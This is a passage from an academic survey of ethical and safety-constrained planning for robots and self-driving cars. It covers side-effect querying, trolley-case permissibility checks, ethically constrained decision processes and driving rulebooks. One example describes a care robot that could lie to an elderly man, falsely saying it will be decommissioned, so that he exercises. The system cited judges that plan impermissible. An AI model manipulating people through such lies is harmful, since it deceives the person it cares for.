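Side effects are the most obvious gap. If S lists only the facts that are true at the end, a robot can break a vase on the way and still achieve all of S. Mechergui and Sreedharan fix this by adding opposite facts, such as "the vase is not broken", so that S includes the intact vase even though nobody mentioned it. Similarly, the engineers at Cruise would surely have expected the pullover to end with nobody under the car. But if every fact has an opposite, achieving all of S means reproducing one exact state. A robot could probably do that without asking questions in fewer than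 13 out of 25 problems.

The assumption also fails when people settle for less because they underestimate the robot. Suppose the best leaves are in a locked cabinet that the person thinks the robot cannot open. The person suggests a plan that uses the second-best leaves, so S contains those, and the robot fetches them without asking even if it can open the cabinet. The benchmark tests could not reveal this failure, because deleting preconditions and negative effects produces modeled people who overestimate what the robot can do. Sikes and Sreedharan also tested only overestimation. They added facts to the person's idea of the starting state and kept only the cases in which this shortened the person's plan.

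Other wishes concern what happens on the way to the goal. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist, who does not know about the metro, expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. The metro reaches the museum but skips both. A designer can record such wishes in the end state, with facts like "has crossed the river", but only after thinking of them.

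Tulli and colleagues automatically look for what a stated goal leaves out. People rarely ask for what they consider unavoidable, so the planner searches the person's model for bottlenecks, which are states that every route to the goal must pass through. It tries to include all of them and asks questions only if it cannot. It collects the bottlenecks from each of a set of possible models, so it doesn't need to know the person's exact model.

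On simulated 8×8 grids, the method took 3.2 questions on average. Asking about every bottleneck took 11.6 in three of the four environments and 3.2 in the other, where the method saved no questions. A larger set of possible models can only add bottlenecks to consider. The method also misses anything the person thought likely but avoidable, such as passing a bakery that lies on most routes. Tulli and colleagues have not tested it with people yet.

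All these methods need a vocabulary that covers what matters, because neither S nor any question can include something that no fact records. They also consult only one person, as the basic assistance game does, so a passenger who says that close passes don't matter removes the cyclist's safety from the goal.

### From goals to reward functions

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the idea to Markov decision processes. They represent a person's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states. The frequency must be zero for a state to avoid and above zero for one to reach. A reward function satisfies its writer if every policy the writer thinks the robot might choose meets these limits in the writer's own model. It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the robot's model breaks a limit. Unlike the definition for goals, this one considers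 only optimal policies.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. No reward function can therefore both look right to the supervisor and make the robot press the safe switch. They conclude that there may be no single true reward function to recover, which they see as a problem for inverse reward design.

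However, the switch example depends on the form of the reward. In the paper's notation, a reward depends on a state and the action taken there. The robot takes no action in an end state, so the reward can only favour one switch over the other. With the form R(s, a, s′) used earlier, the supervisor could assign a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state, which would be correct whichever switch led there.

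Their algorithm assumes that the writer expects the robot to follow a policy that is optimal in the writer's model. The writer cannot want to avoid a state that at least one optimal policy visits, so the robot treats the states that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden. Every optimal policy must visit any state the writer wants the robot to reach, so the robot treats the states that all of them visit as possibly required. It looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and reaches every possibly required one, and asks about particular states if it cannot find one. A state that the writer thought impossible, such as the robot standing on a table, automatically counts as possibly forbidden.

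In five kinds of grid world, with grids of up to 12×12, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions and by design broke no expectations. A modified version of inverse reward design broke about one to six on average. The comparison favors the algorithm, because the modified version could not ask questions and left out the original's probability calculation. The simulated answers were always correct, and the robot was again given the person's model. The framework also excludes plain coding errors in the reward function.

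### Asking which side effects are acceptable

A robot can also ask about side effects without a model of what the person believes. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a scene into those the robot may change, those it must leave alone, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the uncertain ones alone until the person permits a change. In the paper's example, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile.

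The method first discards features that the robot would have no reason to change, whatever the answer, such as a box that blocks no useful route. The robot may then ask one question about a fixed number of features. It uses minimax regret to choose the question with the smallest worst-case loss compared with asking a different question.

Suppose a robot's known safe route takes 20 steps, a route across the carpet takes 8, and a route that requires opening the door takes 14. The robot may ask the person about only the carpet or the door. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the person forbids dirtying it but would have allowed opening the door, so the robot takes 6 more steps than necessary. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the person forbids opening it but would have allowed dirtying the carpet, so the robot takes 12 more. The robot should ask about the carpet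 because the worst-case loss is smaller, and it can work this out without knowing how likely each answer is.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6×6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm matched the questions found by exhaustive search with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when there were many more relevant features than it could ask about. The algorithm does not scale easily. When Mechergui and Sreedharan ran it on their own grid worlds with every feature uncertain, it solved none of them within 30 minutes.

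If every route changes something the robot isn't sure it may change, the robot has no policy it knows is safe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) give an algorithm for this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. It tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

These methods compare the outcome with the scene as the robot found it, whereas goal alignment compares it with the scene the person expected. Using the original scene means the robot doesn't have to guess what the person believes, but it may have to ask about changes that anybody would expect.

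The robot's model may also leave out the harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, a 2022 article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, with nothing in its model to represent the damage. One remedy is to learn from people's feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper, the robot chooses which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request, based on how much it expects to learn. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, instead have a person make small changes to the robot's surroundings. In their tests, this reduced side effects without preventing the robot from completing its task. They also studied how willing people were to make such changes.

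Recent user studies examine how a robot should ask people for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for a real robot arm to request demonstrations: asking without context, acting out its current policy first, or explaining the request in terms of particular features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests whether explanations help people answer a robot's questions about a coffee task. That study showed people the robot's possible movements in simulation, because carrying out arbitrary movements on a real robot would be unsafe. A safety filter would have removed the danger but left only acceptable behaviour to ask about.

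## Judging a whole plan by ethical principles

A designer can write down once what no plan may do and have the planner check every plan against it, instead of asking people which side effects they mind for each new task. Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed this for classical planners in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to the first law of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

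### Constraints against harm

Weld and Etzioni define two constraints on a condition C:

- dont-disturb(C): if C holds at the start, no action in the plan may make it false.
- restore(C): the plan may make C false along the way, but if C held at the start it must hold again at the end.

A planner must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but an order overrides a restore constraint. Neither kind of constraint requires the planner to fix anything that was already wrong. Doing nothing therefore satisfies any set of these constraints, so they can never contradict each other.

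Before adding an action to a plan, the planner tests each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint. If an effect threatens one, the planner has four options:

1. Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start.
2. Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the action runs.
3. Evade it, by arranging for some other fact to keep the constraint satisfied.
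4. Refuse the action and look for another.

Suppose the constraint is that every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a paper that has no tape copy. It cannot disavow the threat, because the paper exists at the start, and it cannot confront the threat, because deletion always removes the file. It can copy the paper to tape first or refuse to delete it.

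The test is quick, although ruling out actions can force the planner to search longer for a plan that works. A bigger weakness is that a constraint is either kept or broken. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette means breaking some eggs, and the question is how many. They also assume that the planner knows the whole starting state and that nothing changes except through its own actions, which is never true on a road. They leave largely open the second half of Asimov's law, which would require the planner to prevent harm by others. Such a planner might spend all its time looking for danger, and they suspect that users would find it "extremely annoying".

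### From single actions to whole plans

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, assign numerical values to actions and facts so that a planner can weigh good against harm. Most earlier work in machine ethics, the study of programs that make moral judgements, judged one action at a time, which can mislead. Suppose a care robot finds a patient's walking frame in a puddle. A dry floor is worth 5 and a frame within reach is worth 2. Moving the frame away lowers the total from 2 to 0, mopping raises it to 5, and putting the frame back raises it to 7. A rule against any action that lowers the total would forbid the first step, so the floor would stay wet.

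The modeller has to supply a function u that gives a number to every fact and every action the agent can take. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral, and a positive number means good. The utility of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. This sum excludes action values, which need not match the values of the actions' effects because some ethical theories hold that an act can be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences. The model also includes events that happen at set times whatever the agent does, such as a trolley rolling forward.

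Only the final state counts towards a plan's utility. If a plan injures somebody and heals them before it ends, the injury doesn't affect the plan's utility. To make it count, the modeller has to add a fact that stays true after the person heals, such as "somebody has been hurt".

With these ingredients, Lindner and colleagues define six checks:

- Deontological: every action in the plan has a value of zero or more.
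- Utilitarian: no state that the agent could have reached has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- Do no harm: every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had left out any one or more of the plan's actions.
- Asimovian: for every bad fact in the final state, no other course of action would have avoided it.
- Do no instrumental harm: no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
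- Double effect: the plan passes the deontological check, the goal includes something good, the goal includes nothing bad, the plan passes the instrumental-harm check, and the final state's utility is above zero.

A fact is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions and replaying the plan makes part of the goal fail.

### The two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues try the checks on two well-known thought experiments. In the lever case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man.

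The goal in both models is that the five survive. They are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth 1 alive and −1 dead. Acting therefore ends with a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing with 1 − 5 = −4, in both cases. As actions, pulling has a value of 0 and pushing −1. Applying each definition to both options gives these verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing (lever) | Push the man | Do nothing (footbridge) |
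|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

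The utilitarian check depends only on the totals, so it cannot distinguish the cases. The do-no-harm check replays the plan with actions removed. Without the pull, the trolley stays on the main track and the one man lives, so pulling caused his death. Doing nothing passes because there are no actions to remove. The Asimovian check rejects both options because each brings about a death that the other avoids.

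The instrumental-harm check tests whether a harm is a means to the plan's goal by keeping the action and deleting the harmful effect. In the case where the trolley is diverted, if the man on the side track did not die, the trolley would still have left the main track and the five would still be alive, so his death is a side effect. In the case where a man is pushed from a bridge, deleting "the man is dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves him on the bridge. The trolley then kills the five, so his death is a means.

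Longer plans need many replays, because several actions can share responsibility for a result. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that somebody can see an object, the person can still see it when the light from only one action is deleted. Deleting the light from both shows that it was a means. But deleting every occurrence of an effect can also hide its role. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing one press changes whether the lamp ends up on, but removing both does not. The definitions therefore cover every combination of deletions.

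Replaying the plan also makes this do-no-harm check different from Weld and Etzioni's constraints. Their constraints allow a plan that relieves a harm and later brings it back, because the harm existed at the start. Lindner and colleagues' check rejects this plan, because leaving out the later action would have spared somebody the harm.

The footbridge verdict depends on how the modeller worded the facts. "Dead on the track" combines the man's death with the position of his body. If the modeller had instead used a neutral fact, "the man is on the track", and a bad one, "the man is dead", deleting only the death would leave a living man on the track who would still stop the trolley. His death would no longer count as a means, so the instrumental-harm check would permit the push. The double-effect check would still reject it, but only because the modeller had given pushing a value of −1. Philosophers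 call this the problem of closeness, and the modeller's choice of facts settles it for the planner.

The double-effect check can also reject every option. In the footbridge case, it forbids pushing the man, and it forbids doing nothing because the outcome's overall value is below zero. The check is designed for plans that reach a goal, and doing nothing doesn't save the five people, but a machine on the bridge still has to either push or do nothing.

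The formal definitions also don help anyone choose among the six. Nallur (2020) surveyed the field in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain. The survey also found that many projects test their programs on dilemmas and count the intended verdict as success. By that standard, every row of the table except the Asimovian one could count as a success, depending on which verdict a project intended.

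### The cost of each check

The deontological check requires the least computation. A program looks up the value of each action in the plan, which takes time proportional to the plan's length.

Do-no-harm is much harder to check. A plan fails if removing some set of its actions avoids a harm, and a program can confirm that a given set does so with a single replay. The obvious way to show that a plan passes is to try every set, which takes 32 replays for 5 actions and over a billion for 30. Problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof like this belong to a class called co-NP. Lindner and colleagues proved that this check is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any co-NP-complete problem.

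Their proof starts with the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies the formula. They build a plan with one action for each variable, and each action makes its variable true. Removing an action leaves its variable false, so choosing which actions to remove amounts to choosing an assignment. They arrange the effects so that removing a set of actions avoids the harm exactly when the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

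The instrumental-harm check is co-NP-complete for much the same reason, except that the argument applies to effects instead of actions. Checking double effect is also co-NP-complete, because it includes the instrumental-harm check and its other four conditions are easy to test.

The utilitarian and Asimovian checks involve every course of action open to the agent, including those unrelated to the plan. Both are PSPACE-complete, as hard as classical planning. Any planning problem can be turned into a utilitarian check by giving all its facts a value of zero and adding two new facts worth 1 each. One new action can always achieve the first fact, and another can achieve the second only once the original goal holds. The plan that achieves just the first fact is then permissible only if the second cannot be achieved, meaning that the original problem has no plan. A planning problem can be turned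 into an Asimovian check by counting failure to reach the goal as a harm. Doing nothing is then permissible only if the goal already holds or no plan can reach it.

These results mean that checking a finished plan can, in the worst case, be as hard as finding one, though a short plan with one bad fact may be quick to check. A utilitarian designer gains little by checking a plan's ethics only after it is finished, because the check requires searching the alternatives again.

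### Explaining a verdict

Fixing a forbidden plan requires knowing why it was forbidden. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) generate these reasons automatically in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. If the second and third actions of a plan are both bad, either is a sufficient reason for the deontological check to reject the plan. Their "necessary reason" lists both actions, because replacing only one would still leave the plan forbidden.

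A user can also ask why the plan does one thing rather than another. The system adds the user's suggestion to the planning problem as a requirement, has the planner solve the problem again under a chosen principle, and compares the reasons for the verdicts on the two plans. If no plan can follow both the suggestion and the principle, the system finds a plan without the principle and explains how that plan violates it. An earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), describes a care robot that wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. The robot can beg him, or falsely tell him that it will be decommissioned unless it keeps him healthy. The system explains that the second plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. This explanation only repeats the value that a modeller gave to lying, so it doesn't explain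 why lying is bad in this case.

The 2022 system simplifies the do-no-harm principle to make planning under it practical. A plan counts as causing a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. The planner can track this with one extra marker per bad fact, without replaying the plan. However, this test also counts a plan as causing harm that would have happened anyway.

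Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online with 300 people and analysed 245 responses. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever case, with a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm explanation, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case. Half the versions also discussed the alternative of not pulling the lever. Participants who had read the deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot much less likely to approve the push than those who had read the utilitarian one. They cannot have just copied the first verdict, because the deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved pulling the lever. Discussing the alternative made no statistically significant difference.

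The deontological group had read only that pulling a lever "is not inherently bad". Nobody had told them how the robot valued pushing, so they must have guessed, and in this case their guess matched what the designers intended. With less familiar actions, a user could fully understand the principle and still predict the wrong verdict.

### Proving that an agent picks the most ethical plan

Formal methods can also prove properties of the program that chooses between plans. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed an agent for unmanned aircraft that normally follows plans already checked against the rules of the air. When none of these plans works, the agent gets new ones from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. It chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious and breaks ties by the number of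 violations.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The concerns, from least to most grave, are damaging the aircraft, hitting airport hardware, hitting a person and hitting a manned aircraft. Turning right risks the first and third, and continuing straight on risks the fourth. The agent turns left, which risks only the first two.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified such an agent by model checking, in which a program explores every way that another program can run. They proved that the agent always chooses the available plan that it believes is most ethical. This guarantee is considerably limited because the agent's beliefs may be false. Cruise's taxi could have met the same standard in 2023, since its software had mistakenly registered the woman as being at the side of the car.

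The proof also does not check whether the ranking is right. In the code printed for the brake scenario, the ranking is reversed, running from 4 for damaging the aircraft itself down to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the rule in the article's text, these numbers would send the aircraft straight on. The agent turned left, so this is presumably a mistake in the printed code. But an agent with a reversed ranking would pass the same verification, because it would choose the best plan by that ranking.

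Nallur objects that the method assumes a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The brake scenario contradicts the objection about plans, because it has three competing routes. The objection about foresight is stronger, because designers have to list the concerns for every phase of flight in advance. The ranking also ignores likelihood, so a plan with a remote chance of hitting a manned aircraft counts as worse than one that will almost certainly hit a person.

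What a designer should verify is still unsettled. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that collecting values from the people affected is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, partly because some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

### Policies limited by an ethical theory

The trolley models are deterministic. Suppose instead that the push stops the trolley only with probability p. Its expected utility is then −1 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 6, which is higher than the −4 for doing nothing whenever p is above 0.2. A push that fails three times in four would therefore pass a utilitarian check based on expected utility. It is less obvious how to extend the other principles to uncertain outcomes, because someone would have to decide how probable a harm must be before a plan counts as causing it.

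Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, build ethical limits into a Markov decision process. Their planner finds the policy π with the highest expected reward Vᵖ(π) among those that satisfy a moral principle ρ:

maximise Vᵖ(π) subject to ρ(π)

The task stays in the reward and the ethics in the constraint, so a designer can change one without disturbing the other. They give three examples of ρ, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory:

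- Divine command theory: the policy has zero probability of entering any state on a forbidden list.
- Prima facie duties: each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a set tolerance.
- Virtue ethics: in every state, the policy takes an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

All three become linear constraints on how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. Standard linear programming can then find the best policy, so the planner doesn't have to generate policies and reject them one by one.

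The experiments used a simulated car in a small city. On each road, the car sees whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy and then drives 10 miles an hour below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 above it. Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the value lost compared with a car under no ethical limits, where value reflects travel time. Over three trips, these were the results:

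| Limit on the car | Price of morality |
|---|---|
| Never speed | 15–20% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties, strictest tolerance (3) | 16–24% |
| Duties, loosest tolerance (9) | 7–19% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21–28% |
| Imitate cautious drivers who also avoid highways and busy places | 30–94% |

The full list of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars lowered the car's performance by exactly the same amount on every trip. They come from rival theories, but in this model the car's best speeds are the same under both. The designers' choice of forbidden states or examples mattered more than which theory they used.

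When the ethical limit includes a tolerance, the planner uses all of it. At the loosest setting, the car sometimes speeds on the first road and drives at the normal limit there even among heavy pedestrian traffic, then drives well for the rest of the trip. The people near that first road bear the risk. The planner is still optimizing, as an ordinary planner does when it steers towards the cyclist, but now within the ethical limit.

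A zero-probability rule, by contrast, can be too strict. It works here because the forbidden states are speeds, which the car controls. If collisions were also forbidden, the car could comply only by not driving, since every trip carries some risk of a collision.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a car obey a set of requirements, once by editing its reward function and once by filling in the duties framework. One requirement allowed certain risky speeds at most once per trip on average. With the framework, all seven produced the best compliant policy, in 24 minutes on average. Editing the reward function took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies either broke the requirements or made the car drive more slowly than necessary. The sample was small, and the duties framework expresses exactly this kind of limit on the expected number of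 violations, so the difference might have been smaller with another kind of requirement.

Later work lets such constraints express more. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add the idea of a moral community, roughly the set of individuals whose interests count. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats duties to bring something about separately from duties to refrain. Meeting a duty to rescue somebody takes a sequence of actions, which an agent can learn like any other task. For duties to refrain, the paper proposes a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions.

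### Looking back from each possible outcome

A plan's expected value can be high despite a small chance of something terrible, while a zero-probability rule rejects any plan with such a chance. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) uses a different procedure, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines having chosen an option, looks back from each possible outcome, and asks whether the choice was defensible given what was known at the time. An action is permissible if it is defensible from every possible outcome. The framework records both how good outcomes are and which states a theory forbids, so it can apply a consequentialist and a deontological theory to the same decision.

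*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends the procedure from single actions to policies. In its case study, a diabetic man has lost his insulin and could take some from another diabetic's house. Suppose taking it leads to the owner's death with probability 0.1, and leaving it leads to the first man's death with probability 0.6. If the owner dies, somebody could object to the theft, but one could reply that leaving the insulin carried six times the risk of an equally bad outcome. Under a theory that forbids stealing, somebody could object to the theft whatever the outcome, even if nobody dies.

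If every policy is open to some objection, the planner compares how likely each policy is to lead to an outcome that makes it look unacceptable. It can therefore choose a policy even when the theories disagree, unlike a planner that requires a plan to pass every check. The designer must still decide which theories to include and supply the probabilities. The computation grows exponentially, so the method is hard to apply to problems much larger than the insulin case.

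## Ranking driving plans by prioritised rules

A moving car has to do something within the next second, so a check that can forbid every option is little help. Rulebooks avoid this by ranking plans instead of permitting or forbidding them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which was owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

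### How a rulebook compares two plans

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The trajectory includes everyone in the scene, so a rule can measure what happens to pedestrians and other drivers as well as to the car.

Censi and colleagues prefer to score speeding by how long the car spends above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the size of the excess. If the rule instead returned 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that had to speed for a moment could keep speeding without worsening its score. They suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down still improves the score when the car cannot avoid a collision.

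The rules have priorities, but the ranking can be incomplete. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the rulebook may leave their order open. Write r(x) for the degree to which trajectory x violates rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a more important rule. If y is not also at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not compare them and the planner may choose either.

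By definition, a rulebook ranks trajectories without excluding any as infeasible. If a child runs into the road and every available trajectory ends in a collision, a planner with a hard constraint against collisions has no plan left, but a planner with a rulebook takes the least bad trajectory.

### Passing an obstacle

Censi and colleagues give an example in which an obstacle stands in the car's lane. Trajectory a ends at the obstacle. Trajectory b squeezes past without leaving the lane, while c and d cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Four rules apply:

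| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacle clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with their order left open. The other three trajectories all beat a because they do better on blockage. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal.

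Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and the two are equal on blockage, the only rule above clearance, so b is not at least as good as c. But c does worse than b on lane keeping, and they are also equal on the only rule above that, so c is not at least as good as b. The two are therefore not comparable, and the same argument applies to b and d.

If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks first, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line. In planning tests for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe, the car's planned path past a stationary vehicle changed in the same way.

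Designers can start with a partial ranking, such as one that holds in every country, and make it more specific. The method permits three changes:

1. Priority refinement ranks two rules whose order was open, such as lane keeping and clearance.
2. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their violations with positive weights.
3. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

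Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference the rulebook already contains. Adding a rule anywhere else could reverse one. For example, if a designer put a second lane-keeping rule above blockage, plan a would beat plans c and d, although it lost to both before. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could use these changes to complete it without contradicting it.

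At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering every rule of the road in Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200.

### Ranking collisions by fault

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another car from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore propose a weaker requirement that the car never cause a collision and that it drive carefully enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, turns the legal duty of care into formulas.

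They argue that test mileage cannot serve the same purpose. Showing that a car causes at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers, would take about 30 billion miles of testing. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

For a car following another in the same lane, the model sets a minimum gap. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and only then starts to brake:

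gap = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's acceleration during the response time, b is the braking the rear car can reliably achieve, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If b is 6 instead, the gap falls to about 36 metres. The formula comes from physics, but people have to decide how hard a following car should be expected to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle these parameters with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

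*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide longitudinally (along the lane). Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts that self-driving cars would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. That prediction covers only the accidents the cars cause, not all the accidents they will be in.

Censi and colleagues express the same idea in a rulebook by splitting the collision rule in two, giving avoidance of collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoidance of those that somebody else causes. They tested the effect by presenting the planner with two fictitious vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so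 it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and lowered the impact speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way there.

The car accepted a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Fault has some moral weight here apart from anyone's legal costs, because swerving would have moved the collision onto the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong. Critics could object that the ranking also protects the manufacturer, which may have to pay when the car is at fault.

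The strictness of the ranking is harder to defend, because it would make a car choose a severe collision that was someone else's fault over a light bump that was its own. A designer could avoid this by putting a rule about total harm above both fault rules, or by using a cost function that divides risk among road users.

The objection applies only when every option involves a collision. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* requires a car to veer into the next lane if an object suddenly appears in front of it, even if that breaks rules about lane lines, provided veering causes no other collision. The car must do this even if somebody else put the object there.

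### Uncertain outcomes

The original rulebook compares trajectories whose outcomes are already known, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026) adapts the method in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. Each rule gets a risk measure, which reduces the range of possible violations to one number, and a tolerance. The planner then compares trajectories by

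max(risk − tolerance, 0)

so all trajectories within the tolerance count as equally good on that rule. Without a tolerance, the collision rule would decide almost every choice, because two trajectories rarely carry exactly the same collision risk. Progress would matter only in a tie.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. There is another 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation, and a further 1% chance that somebody will cross only if it brakes hard. The car has four options:

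- It can keep its speed and its position in the lane.
- It can slow gently, at 1 metre per second squared.
- It can brake hard and stop before reaching the pedestrians.
- It can keep its speed but move 1 metre out of its lane, which leaves enough room to avoid a collision.

The collision rule measures a violation as the square of the speed at impact. Keeping speed gives a violation of 225 with probability 0.001, so the expected violation is 0.225. Slowing gently gives a violation of 175 with probability 0.01, so the expected violation is 1.75. Slowing gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, which makes the expected violation almost eight times as high. The other two options avoid a collision in every case.

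Collision avoidance ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. The best option depends on how the designer measures collision risk:

| Measure of collision risk | Best option |
|---|---|
| The level that the violation stays within with 99.9% probability, tolerance 0 | Keep speed |
| The same with a probability above 99.9%, tolerance 0 | Brake hard, or move over if the lane rule tolerates 1 metre |
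| The worst case, tolerance from 175 up to 225 | Slow gently, if the lane rule tolerates less than 1 metre |

The first measure ignores the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so a collision at full speed does not affect it if the collision is rare enough. Wongpiromsarn also considers conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes and so reflects how bad they are. However, existing algorithms for planning with rulebooks work efficiently only with expected values, and only for rules whose violations add up along the route. The probabilities in the example are invented, and a real planner would have to estimate how often slowing down leads someone to cross.

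### Fitting priorities to human judgements

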